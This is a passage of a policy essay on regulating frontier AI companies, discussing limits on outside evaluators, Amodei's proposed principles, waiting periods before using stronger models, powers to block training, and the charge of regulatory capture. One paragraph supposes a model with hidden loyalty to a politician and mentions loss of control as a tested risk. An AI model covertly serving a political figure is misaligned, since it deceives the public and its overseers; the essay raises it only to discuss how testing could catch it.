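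However, limiting closer watching to institutions is still too broad. The NAACP was an institution, and so are newspapers, trade unions and opposition parties. The justification for closer watching is power over other people, such as the ability to arrest them or to control a model a government depends on. A small charity that uses AI to write leaflets has no such power.

The law could limit evaluators to examining models, training methods and access records, and keep them out of users' conversations and employees' political discussions. It could also forbid them to pass information to the police except in an emergency, and require an outside archive to record every search they make. Without such limits, an evaluator's report might quote an internal message in which an engineer criticised the company's leaders.

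Evaluators can also become too close to the people they watch. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent, but a mixed one. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner posted at Goldman Sachs, in 2012. She later released recordings in which some colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The Fed denied that it had dismissed her over her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though each would need time to learn how a new company worked.

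### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that this work has begun and proposes principles for a law covering every leading AI company. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

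Under the proposed rules described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and the law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

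The plan does well on visibility because outsiders would learn about a model before its release, without needing a leak. It also takes the final decision away from the company. But the principles mainly restrict companies, not the government's own use of AI. The named subjects for testing are biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. A model's hidden loyalty to a politician might count as one of those other risks, but the politician's own government could be running the test.

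The waiting period is the closest thing in the plan to a tripwire. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, puts it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A fixed wait ends even if nobody has tested the model, so the rule would work better if the model could not be used for AI research until an evaluator signed a certificate.

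The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase that needs defining. If the threshold were a 10 per cent improvement over the previous model on some agreed measure, five models in a row could each improve by 9 per cent, for a total gain of 54 per cent, without any of them having to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full wait would prevent this.

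The power to block training is the riskiest part of the plan. If the plan had been law during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government could also have threatened to block the company's next model. The term "unacceptable risk" can be stretched nearly as easily as "subversive" was. Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but whether it would prevent them depends largely on the details of the process.

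One solution would be to treat blocks based on published tests differently from all others. A model that failed a published test would stay blocked until it passed. If officials blocked a model for any other reason, they would have to explain the decision in writing, and the block would expire after two weeks unless a court extended it. The officials who buy AI for the government should have no part in either decision. Training of a dangerous model might resume because a judge was slow, which is a good reason to make the published tests as thorough as possible.

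### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the November plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Responding to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

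Fixed costs are one reason for concern. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 40 per cent for one with $50 million. A limit on the pace of the whole industry could also preserve the leader's position. But the company with the strongest model would have to wait first, which would give its rivals time to catch up. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own models, a large risk for Anthropic to take for an advantage over smaller competitors.

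A rule can benefit both the company that proposed it and the public, so the charge does not settle whether the plan is good. To address the charge, the law could exempt developers whose models are far from the leading edge, and an industry levy could pay for evaluators whom the companies do not choose.

According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks thinks that safety is up to the developers and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". The fear may well be exaggerated, but his alternative leaves a few executives to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Amodei, one of those executives, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution.

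*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, though AIAIAI.FYI notes that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected them to try to regulate AI and the administration to veto whatever they passed. For now, Anthropic's wait and its use of evaluators are voluntary, and the company could end either without asking anyone.
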